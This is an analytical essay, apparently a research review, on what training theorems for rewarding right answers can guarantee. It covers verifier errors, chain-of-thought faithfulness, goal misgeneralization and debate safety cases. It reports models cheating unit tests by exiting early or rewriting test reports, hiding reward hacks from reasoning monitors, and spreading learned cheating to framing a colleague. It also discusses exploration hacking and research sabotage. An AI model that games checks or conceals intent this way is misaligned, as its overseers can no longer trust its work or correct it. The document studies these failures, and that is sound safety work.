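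Woodward's classification also includes causal robustness, which means that a relationship still holds when someone intervenes on one of its variables. Rad and colleagues intervened on $J$ by reversing verdicts at rates they chose, and the direction of learning changed as predicted. This is better evidence that $J$ matters than any number of derivations would be. But another developer cannot use it to infer the value of $J$ in another run, because the experimenters set $J$ themselves.

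### Premises that no theorem has varied

Models can agree because they share an assumption that nobody thought to question. Kuorikoski and colleagues mention a case that the philosopher William Wimsatt found in evolutionary biology. Many models gave the result that selection between groups has no effect, but they all shared a hidden assumption that produced it. In their 2012 reply, Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that if researchers never question their field's core assumptions, no amount of robustness analysis will help.

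The training theorems share several assumptions of this kind:

- **Separate questions.** Six of the seven either treat each question separately or assume an optimum over all possible policies, which has the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the assumption only because they describe no learning process.
- **Uncapped updates.** None of the derivations includes GRPO's cap on how much an update can shift the policy, although the cap is one proposed explanation for improvement under random rewards.
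- **A fixed standard of reward.** A response's chance of acceptance stays the same throughout training. This fails if developers repair the verifier during a run, or if a reward model continues to learn.

No theorem in the table predicts how a policy learns to exploit systematic errors either. The general formula covers some of these errors, because it allows some wrong responses to earn more than others, as long as none earns as much as a right one. But it doesn't cover cases where a wrong response earns just as much, as happened with "python" at full acceptance. The formula also treats questions separately, so it can't represent a habit that earns the reward on all of them. To explain that collapse, theorists would have to change both assumptions together, letting questions share parameters and letting the verifier's errors depend on a feature that many responses can have.

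## From right answers to intended behaviour

If a verifier never makes an error on a training question, then $J = 1$ throughout the run, and the theorems give a developer good reason to expect more right answers to those questions. This supports the second of the five claims people make about a trained model. The later claims, about the model's reasoning and its behaviour outside training, need more evidence than a perfect answer checker provides.

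### Whether the reasoning produces the answer

A model can write a chain of thought that has nothing to do with its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to study how RLVR affects this.

The first is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Suppose a model answers question $q$ with a chain of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) followed by the answer $y$. Yu and colleagues keep only the first $k$ tokens of the chain, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it still gives $y$. Then

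$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. In the dice example, suppose the model gives "1/2" a probability of 0.95 after the full chain. If the probability is also 0.95 at every earlier cut, the model had its answer before it wrote anything, and CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.95 after that, CIR is about 0.31.

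The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. They call SR permissive because a chain can score 1 without containing every necessary step.

Neither measure is about correctness. The flawed argument for "5/11" in the dice example can score well on both.

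Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 automatically scored puzzles, such as rotating a matrix or unscrambling letters. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion, on 20,000 examples per task. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose starting accuracy they had used to choose the tasks. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning chain short on those tasks hardly changed the answer.

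Some of the chains of thought had clearly stopped helping the model reach its answers. On a matrix task, the model's accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama's entire chain of thought at the end of training was "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's formatting instructions.

A low CIR can have a harmless explanation. If a model solves a problem in the first tenth of its chain and spends the rest checking, its CIR can't exceed 0.1, even though the first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues therefore made a second comparison. I would trust it more than either measure alone if it didn't still use those measures to sort the tasks.

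They trained the same model again with a prompt that told it to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So on the first group of tasks, training improved the answers without any help from the written reasoning.

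This result means that the premise about reasoning in Wen and colleagues' theorem can fail on a question where the premise about answers holds perfectly. If the answer to a question doesn't depend on the chain, correct and incorrect chains reach the right answer equally often, so $\alpha = \beta$. The expected advantage of a correct chain is then zero, and the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning.

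### How far this conflicts with the claim that RLVR improves reasoning

The conflict is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Wen and colleagues asked whether a judge accepted the reasoning as correct, while Yu and colleagues asked whether the model used it and whether a reader could follow it. Both sets of results would hold for a model that wrote flawless proofs but never used them.

The two papers also studied different tasks. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the puzzles, the two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where it improved by less, SR fell on 63% of tasks. The papers mostly agree on mathematics, but the puzzle results are evidence against the broader claim that rewarding right answers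 strengthens reasoning on any task.

The starting model seems to matter a good deal. Tasks that began with a high CIR or SR tended to end with one (the rank correlations were 0.40 and 0.62). Yu and colleagues suspected that on the worst tasks the model hardly ever produced useful reasoning for the reward to reinforce. On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, they trained the model before RLVR to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without worked solutions, CIR was about 0.05 and SR below 0.1 after RLVR. With only 64, they were about 0.4 and 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of solutions.

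Yu and colleagues' other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. But a model can learn to game a measure used as a reward. For example, it could raise SR by repeating the question in its chain of thought. To prevent this, they deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and still found gains. A model might also raise CIR by holding back an answer it already had until the last few words. Comparing it with a model trained to answer directly would help detect this.

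### Penalizing what a model writes

Rewards on reasoning are riskier when they depend on what the model admits. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

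- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of hacks grew in line with the features in the solutions, hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned openly fell by only about a tenth.

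The replicator equation predicts this shift. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.5 if the chain of thought mentions it. A silent shortcut then earns 1 and an open one 0.5, so silent shortcuts become more common relative to open ones throughout training. Whether shortcuts as a whole become rarer depends on how much honest attempts earn. If honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, they earn less on average than either kind of shortcut and become less common relative to both. The penalty's error is systematic because it misses exactly the shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

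Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the other run, though this is only one pair of small runs.

Google and Anthropic have both accidentally trained against their models' chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents make a model's conduct harder to interpret. Developers might mistake bad behaviour for an honest error because the chain of thought gives no sign of intent. If they then train a later model on these chains, it could inherit the habit.

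Models can also learn to cheat without saying so, even when training doesn't penalise what they write. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming tasks with easily cheated tests. They rewarded the reasoning only for correct formatting. When they added a KL penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning more often described an attempt to solve the problem properly. Removing rewards on reasoning therefore removes one cause of misleading reasoning but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest.

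### Equal reward, different behaviour

Even if a model's reasoning is sound and produces its answers on every training question, its behaviour elsewhere remains open. Suppose that all the training questions ask for the probability that several fair dice have an odd sum. The right answer is always 1/2, however many dice there are. Compare two policies:

- Policy A counts the outcomes and works out the probability.
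- Policy B answers "1/2" to any question about odd sums.

A perfect verifier gives both policies full reward on every training question. But they give different answers when asked for the probability that two loaded dice have an odd sum, where each die lands on an odd number two thirds of the time. The sum is odd when exactly one die is odd, which has probability $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$. Policy A gives this answer, and policy B still outputs 1/2.

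More training on the same questions doesn't help, because if a model sometimes behaves like A and sometimes like B, all its answers earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The policy the developer ends up with depends on the starting model and on how earlier training steps changed the network's shared parameters. Adding questions about loaded dice would separate A from B, but other pairs of policies would still agree on all the training questions and differ elsewhere.

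Researchers named this problem goal misgeneralization in work published in 2021 and 2022. In the best-known example, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but it was equally consistent with "get the coin" and "go right".

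Language models do this too. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with a hint to the answer in the prompt. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the experimenters removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. Copying a correct hint gives a right answer, so checking answers during training reveals no error. Because the experimenters planted the hint, the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

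*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) gives a less artificial example, in which a model learned to gain administrator rights on simulated Linux machines. When rewarded only for success, it raised its success rate within 20 rounds on held-out machines from 76% to 88% at the best checkpoint. With further training, held-out success fell under all four versions of the reward. Success on the training machines stayed high, so the decline did not show in the training reward. After 1,000 steps, the model was still good at the task, with held-out success of 83% under the success-only reward and 75% with an added bonus for finishing in fewer rounds.

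The differences may not appear in tests either. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, doubts that recent incidents come from models with hidden long-term plans. He thinks current models mostly pursue reward or a grader's approval, but points out that a model with a real long-term objective could behave identically to one merely gaming a test. The same caution applies to good news. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is an improvement whatever its cause, but how far it extends beyond the tests depends on that cause.

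### How learned cheating spreads

So far we have assumed a perfect verifier. In practice, developers train one model on many kinds of task, and the verifier for one of them may be easy to cheat. Rewarding the model for cheating on that task could also affect its behaviour on the others.

According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that language models that learned to cheat in the company's programming environments went on to show misaligned behaviour in unrelated evaluations. The cheats were crude, such as making a program exit with a success code before the tests ran, or altering the test report so that every result read "passed".

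Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models in two settings. In the first, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the second, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats, and the prompts didn't mention them. All four models learned to cheat in the first setting, under most strengths of the KL penalty, but only the two Olmo models did in the second.

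The wider effects were uneven. These are the results for the Olmo models that learned about the cheats from documents:

| Model | Misaligned responses, averaged over tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase comes from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly worse than a copy trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The difference was less clear for the smaller model because its copy had also become more misaligned. For two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so cheating during training can't explain all of the increase.

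Golechha and colleagues' results support the claim that cheating sometimes spreads to unrelated behaviour, though how much it spreads varies greatly between models and tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes a stronger claim, describing reward hacking as highly generalizable. Even the weaker claim matters for a conditional guarantee. A developer could confirm the tracking premise on every mathematics question, and a flawed checker for code could still cause the model to behave badly in conversation.

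Text that carries no reward can also change how a model behaves. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to hack rewards but did not demonstrate it. Reward hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents.

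### A theorem about the procedure a model learns

It is still possible to prove what a model will learn from rewards on answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that a simple transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns one specific step-by-step procedure and applies it to harder questions than those it trained on.

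Their task uses $2n$ points arranged in two separate chains of $n$ points each. The prompt lists the links in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the last point of the chain containing the starting point. The model can write other points first, and it stops as soon as it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

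Ran-Milo and colleagues first show that the model has to reason. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the last point in a single step once the chains are long enough. The task therefore differs from the puzzles on which Yu and colleagues' models did just as well without a chain of thought.

They then show that the reward alone doesn't determine the procedure. A model can follow the links forward, one at a time, until it reaches the end. It can also wander, mostly backward and occasionally forward. Because it almost never leaves its chain, it still gets to the right end, though this can take arbitrarily long. Both procedures earn nearly full reward, as policies A and B did in the dice example.

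Which one the model learns, if it learns anything, depends on the data. Let $c$ be the share of training examples that start within some fixed number of steps of the end. The positive theorem says that if $c$ is above zero, and all other examples start at least a fixed fraction of the chain away, the model learns to follow the links forward. After a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

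each step it takes is a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from any starting point, including distances that never appeared in training. (Ran-Milo and colleagues think the condition on the other examples is only a by-product of their proof.) The guarantee covers single steps, so long chains need a small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed probability of following 99 links without a mistake is $0.99^{99} \approx 37\%$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it is about 91%, but the bound on training time is 100 times as long.

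The negative theorem covers training data with no easy examples. If every example starts at a distance of at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. The verifier is perfect in both theorems.

The proof explains why easy examples matter so much. An untrained model sometimes makes a long jump, to a point whose distance from the end differs by two or more. After such a jump, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $\bar S$ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is

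$$S = (1-h)\,\bar S + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being a long jump. From two steps away, the model has at most a $0.9^2 = 81\%$ chance of avoiding one, so its chance of success can reach about 90% and depends heavily on whether it moves forward. From 50 steps away, its chance of avoiding one is at most $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$, so its chance of success is within about 0.3 percentage points of 50% whatever it does, and the reward contains almost no information about which steps were good.

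Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on systems of equations where each variable may depend on several others. They tested it on problems of complexity 15:

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, in equal shares | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, in equal shares | 91.6% |

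The model in the last row did almost as well as the one above it, although it had never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. Training on only very easy problems failed. In a simpler version where the relevant variables form a single chain, a model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating the values forward.

This result improves on theorems that treat each question separately. The transformer uses the same parameters for every question and every step, so what it learns on easy examples carries over to hard ones. The result also gives a reason to be less pessimistic about rewarding answers. Many policies can earn full reward, but training is more likely to produce some than others, and in this case theorists can prove which one it produces.

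The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though. The transformer has one layer and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts. Training changes only the attention weights, follows exact average gradients in continuous time, and starts from a model that already steps forward more often than backward. Ran-Milo and colleagues report small experiments in which the main results still hold when they relax most of these conditions. But the preference for moving forward plays the same part as Wen and colleagues' logical coherence, as a helpful tendency the model must already have.

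Symmetry also rules out most shortcuts. The model starts out treating all points alike, and each example assigns points to chains at random, so its behaviour depends only on its probabilities of stepping forward, stepping backward and switching chains. It can't learn a rule such as "answer 7", and that rule wouldn't increase its reward anyway. The dice questions don't prevent shortcuts in this way, because "1/2" is right every time. Designers can sometimes prevent a shortcut by varying the features it would rely on, but they have to know which features those are.

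The test questions also have the same form as the training questions, with two separate chains of $n$ points. The theorem therefore covers longer paths along a chain, but it doesn't constrain what a model does when a chain forks.

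## The measurements a training theorem needs beside it

Each premise of a training theorem needs its own measurement. Most of these measurements require a judge more reliable than the verifier, at least for a small sample of responses.

| Premise | Measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chains of thought reach the right answer more often than incorrect ones ($\alpha > \beta$) | Grade a random sample of chains with the final answer hidden, then compare how often each kind ended in the right answer | Graders miss flawed steps |
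| The verifier accepts right responses more often than wrong ones ($J > 0$) | Have a trusted judge re-grade random samples at several points in training | An average can hide questions with negative $J$ |
| Verifier errors are random | Search for features that predict undeserved reward | The search may miss features that training later makes common |
| Proxy and true reward are correlated | Grade responses from both the reference policy and the trained policy, and compute the correlation within each question | The correlation also depends on how many responses are right |

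### Grading reasoning without the answer

Suppose graders read 200 random chains, including those behind wrong answers, and find 80 correct and 120 incorrect. If 64 of the correct chains and 24 of the incorrect ones ended in the right answer, the estimates are $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a gap of 0.6 with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11. So 200 accurate grades are plenty to establish the sign of a gap this large.

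Estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ won't be accurate if graders judge a chain by its answer. A grader who passed every chain with a right answer and failed all the others would report $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for any model. The audit of the judges behind CoT-Pass@K found that their verdicts depended mostly on whether the chain agreed with the final answer. Graders should therefore see neither the answer key nor the model's final answer, and the chain should stop before it states its result. A grader who can solve the problem will still know what answer the chain should reach, so it helps to ask for the first faulty step instead of an overall verdict. Even accurate grades don't show that the model used its reasoning to reach the answer. Testing that requires intervening on the chain, as Yu and colleagues did.

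### What a sample can establish

The sign of $J$ is also fairly easy to measure. If a trusted judge identifies 200 right and 200 wrong responses, and the verifier accepted 180 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, $J$ is 0.70 with a margin of about 0.07. But the theorem applies to one question at a time. If $J$ is 0.9 on 90% of the questions and −0.9 on the rest, the average is 0.72, but training makes the model worse on that remaining 10%. A few wrong entries in an answer key could produce this pattern, so for at least some questions the judge needs to assess several responses.

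A sample can also put a limit on a small error rate. Suppose the judge checks 300 wrong responses and finds that the verifier accepted none of them. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$, so the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ checks without an error put the rate below roughly $3/n$. (Finding 300 wrong responses takes more work than checking 300 responses. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge has to grade about 3,000.)

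This limit applies only to the policy that produced the sample. Suppose one wrong response in a thousand has a feature that always earns the reward. A sample of 300 wrong responses has a 74% chance of containing none with the feature, and the judge would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Training could still make the feature common. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge that ended with 94% of the outputs reading "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Developers who sampled only the untrained model's ordinary responses probably would not have predicted either problem.

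Random samples therefore need to be supplemented with a deliberate search for verifier errors. One method is to check whether certain words, formats or lengths are more common among the wrong responses that were rewarded during a training run than among those that were not. Another is to attack the verifier directly with unusual inputs. Finding no errors is only weak evidence that there are none. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers found short strings that fooled judges and retrained the judges to reject them. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred before, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

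Correlation needs some care as well. If a fraction $c$ of responses is right and the verifier accepts a fraction $q$, then

$$\text{correlation} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{q(1-q)}}$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones has a correlation of 0.70 with correctness when half of the responses are right, but only 0.45 when 95% are right. The correlation can therefore fall during training because the model has improved, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Reporting $J$ as well lets readers distinguish this from a fall caused by the verifier getting worse.

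### Error rates of real verifiers

The review by Gupta and Joshi, published in October 2026, is the best collection of such measurements so far. Three of the verifiers they discuss have both error rates, from which $J$ follows:

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
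| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on solutions that include planted errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers. They accept 86% to 93% of right answers on average in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where answers take more varied forms. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were right. Small differences in configuration can greatly change how many right answers a checker accepts. Four versions of widely used checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same correct answers written in other forms.

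At least 99% of the mathematics answers these matchers accept are right. This doesn't tell us the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a matcher accepts. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the matcher accepts 90% of its right answers, the matcher could accept 8% of its wrong answers and only about 1% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Unit tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong code, because a few tests can't catch every bug. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong repair that passed the tests. But when language models wrote stricter tests to close such gaps, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

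Language models used as judges usually accept too much, and simple tricks can make this far worse. Single symbols or stock openings raised the average false positive rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B, though only to 6% for OpenAI's o1. Combining several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. According to one study in the review, nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

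Nearly all these rates come from fixed sets of responses, and error rates can change as the model improves. One verifier that works without an answer key had a false positive rate of 32% on responses from weak models and 83% on responses from strong ones. For $J$ to be positive on the strong models' responses, it would have to accept more than 83% of the right ones. It also rejected 49% of right responses on hard problems, against 0.6% on easy ones. The weak and strong models were separate models rather than stages of one training run, so Gupta and Joshi treat the claim that checkers with an answer key get worse during training as a hypothesis.

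They also propose what researchers should report:

- the false positive and false negative rates, or $J$ with a margin of error, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training
- the results of deliberate attacks on any model used as a judge
- a trusted measure of reward beside the training reward
- results for more than one family of models, and for comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for formatting alone

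The last item would help identify models that improve whatever the reward, as some Qwen models do. It also addresses a gap in the evidence, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. But two measurements of $J$ may be too few. In the earlier example with three groups of responses, right answers rose to 97% and then vanished, and measurements at the start and end would not show when the developer should have stopped. The protocol also leaves out $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it covers claims about answers but not about reasoning.

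### A training experiment with leaky tests

A wrong program that passes a unit test once will pass it every time, so the test's errors repeat. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such errors affect a model during training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and thresholds in writing before collecting the data.

The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Zhang rewarded programs for passing the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other, and kept everything else the same. Zhang then scored the models from both arms on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, using the extra tests for those tasks.

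The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other arm, but finished 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, and the 95% confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points. The weak tests therefore inflated the measured reward substantially without a detectable loss of ability. But training improved scores on the new tasks by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third of that gain, and the experiment rules out a large absolute loss more convincingly than a large relative one.

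A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would have more undeserved rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards during training. On the tasks the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

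The check was weakest on hard tasks, where few of the 16 programs passed. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models and found three tasks that the check had rated error-free but on which more than half of the rewards were undeserved. Each rating was based on four or fewer passing programs, and finding no errors in four programs is compatible with an error rate as high as 60%.

The extra tests were imperfect too, and even for three-line programming problems it took several attempts to establish which responses were right. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests in the main experiment and found that 47.6% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang refined the rules for what counted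 as a bug. An earlier check by hand had failed because 8 of its 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests.

Rad and colleagues' theorem for random errors predicts that wrong programs should die out if $J$ is positive. Their share of the rewards stayed flat in two of the three models and declined slightly in the third. The replicator equation predicts a flat share for errors that repeat, because a wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a right one. Zhang also found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching new ones.

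Zhang limits these conclusions to small models, short tasks and brief training. An 800-step follow-up found no growth in undeserved rewards, but it covered only two models, and for one it would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. A larger model on longer tasks might find ways to pass that small models never try, as in the experiments where a planted trigger took over. The design still carries over to other settings, with two runs that differ only in the verifier and a stricter test on tasks outside training.

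### A safety case with its premises in the open

Some future tasks may have no strict test, for example when a system more capable than its supervisors writes a research plan. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could argue that such a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This sketch combines theorems about training with an explicit list of what they leave unproved.

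In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one model answers a question and another looks for flaws in the answer. Suppose the answer is a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the first model traces the function to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes a single step, which depends on the version of a library. A human judge can check the version without understanding the whole program, and the winner earns the reward. The hope is that finding a flaw is easier than hiding one, so the best strategy is to answer correctly.

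Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours, and starts afresh for the next task. The argument that it is safe rests on four claims:

| Claim | What theory can supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with another policy | Proof that efficient players of this kind exist | Whether ordinary training finds them |
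| In any such equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases | Proof that a short debate gives nearly the same verdict as an exhaustive one | Whether the exhaustive debate would reach the truth |
| Continued training during use keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$ | Bounds on the losses from continued training | Whether updates come often enough |
| A system with error rate $\varepsilon$ can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

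The second claim relies on the tracking premise. An exhaustive debate would follow every argument and counterargument and put each final point to a human judge, or to a model that simulates one. Its verdicts are true only if the judges are mostly right. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, which is consistent with the theorem on random errors. They worry more about systematic mistakes, such as those caused by arguments that exploit human biases, and they expect good human judgements to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

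The first claim can fail even with a perfect judge. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If a debater never uses its best counterarguments, training can appear to have converged when it hasn't. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Their diagram of the argument leaves blank the evidence for assuming that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium. It also leaves blank the evidence for stability, the condition that small errors in the steps of an argument don't overturn its conclusion.

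Their fourth claim is harder to establish than the calculation suggests. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per task, errs in 1% of them on average, and needs 50 bad actions for successful sabotage. If errors are independent, 50 errors in one task is practically impossible. But a system that made 50 errors in one task out of five and none in the others would have the same average. UK AISI raises this problem in its research agenda, noting that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while in the worst case a capable model could choose them.

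The theoretical part of such an argument is an asymptotic guarantee, the agenda's term for a proof that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data and long training, will produce a system that meets some specification. The proof has to come with evidence that the real process converges. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes this combination of proof and evidence as a middle way between relying on experiments alone, which can't cover every case, and proving that a finished model behaves safely on any input, which looks too hard.

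Even complete success would not establish that an AI behaves as intended, because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and a correct answer can still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater that keeps to the task may still reveal information through the transcript that it shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues also conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

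### Progress since the safety case

When UK AISI published the safety case, the theorem for its second claim was still unpublished. Earlier versions of debate had a loophole called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. Both debaters can run a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so one of the assertions must be false, but neither can find out which.

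*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to close this loophole. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate and is rewarded for correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats until a human judges the last claim. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't reliably tell which estimates are wrong, so obfuscation no longer helps it earn reward.

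The theorem guarantees that in every approximate equilibrium of a certain kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$. Its two main premises about the questions are that an available prover can answer every smaller question that comes up, and that the argument is stable. Stability is measured by $\rho$. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives $\rho = 4$.

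Each premise may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the theorem guarantees that at least 95% of answers are right, but only if each premise fails on at most one question in 25,600. By the rule for samples without errors, confirming this for one premise would take about 77,000 checked questions with no failures. A sharper proof might allow more failures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had worked. At these settings, however, the theorem guarantees an honest prover only about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, so this check would also take a great many debates.

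If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. But the theorem treats the human judgement in the last round as true, and it doesn't show that ordinary training reaches the equilibrium. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

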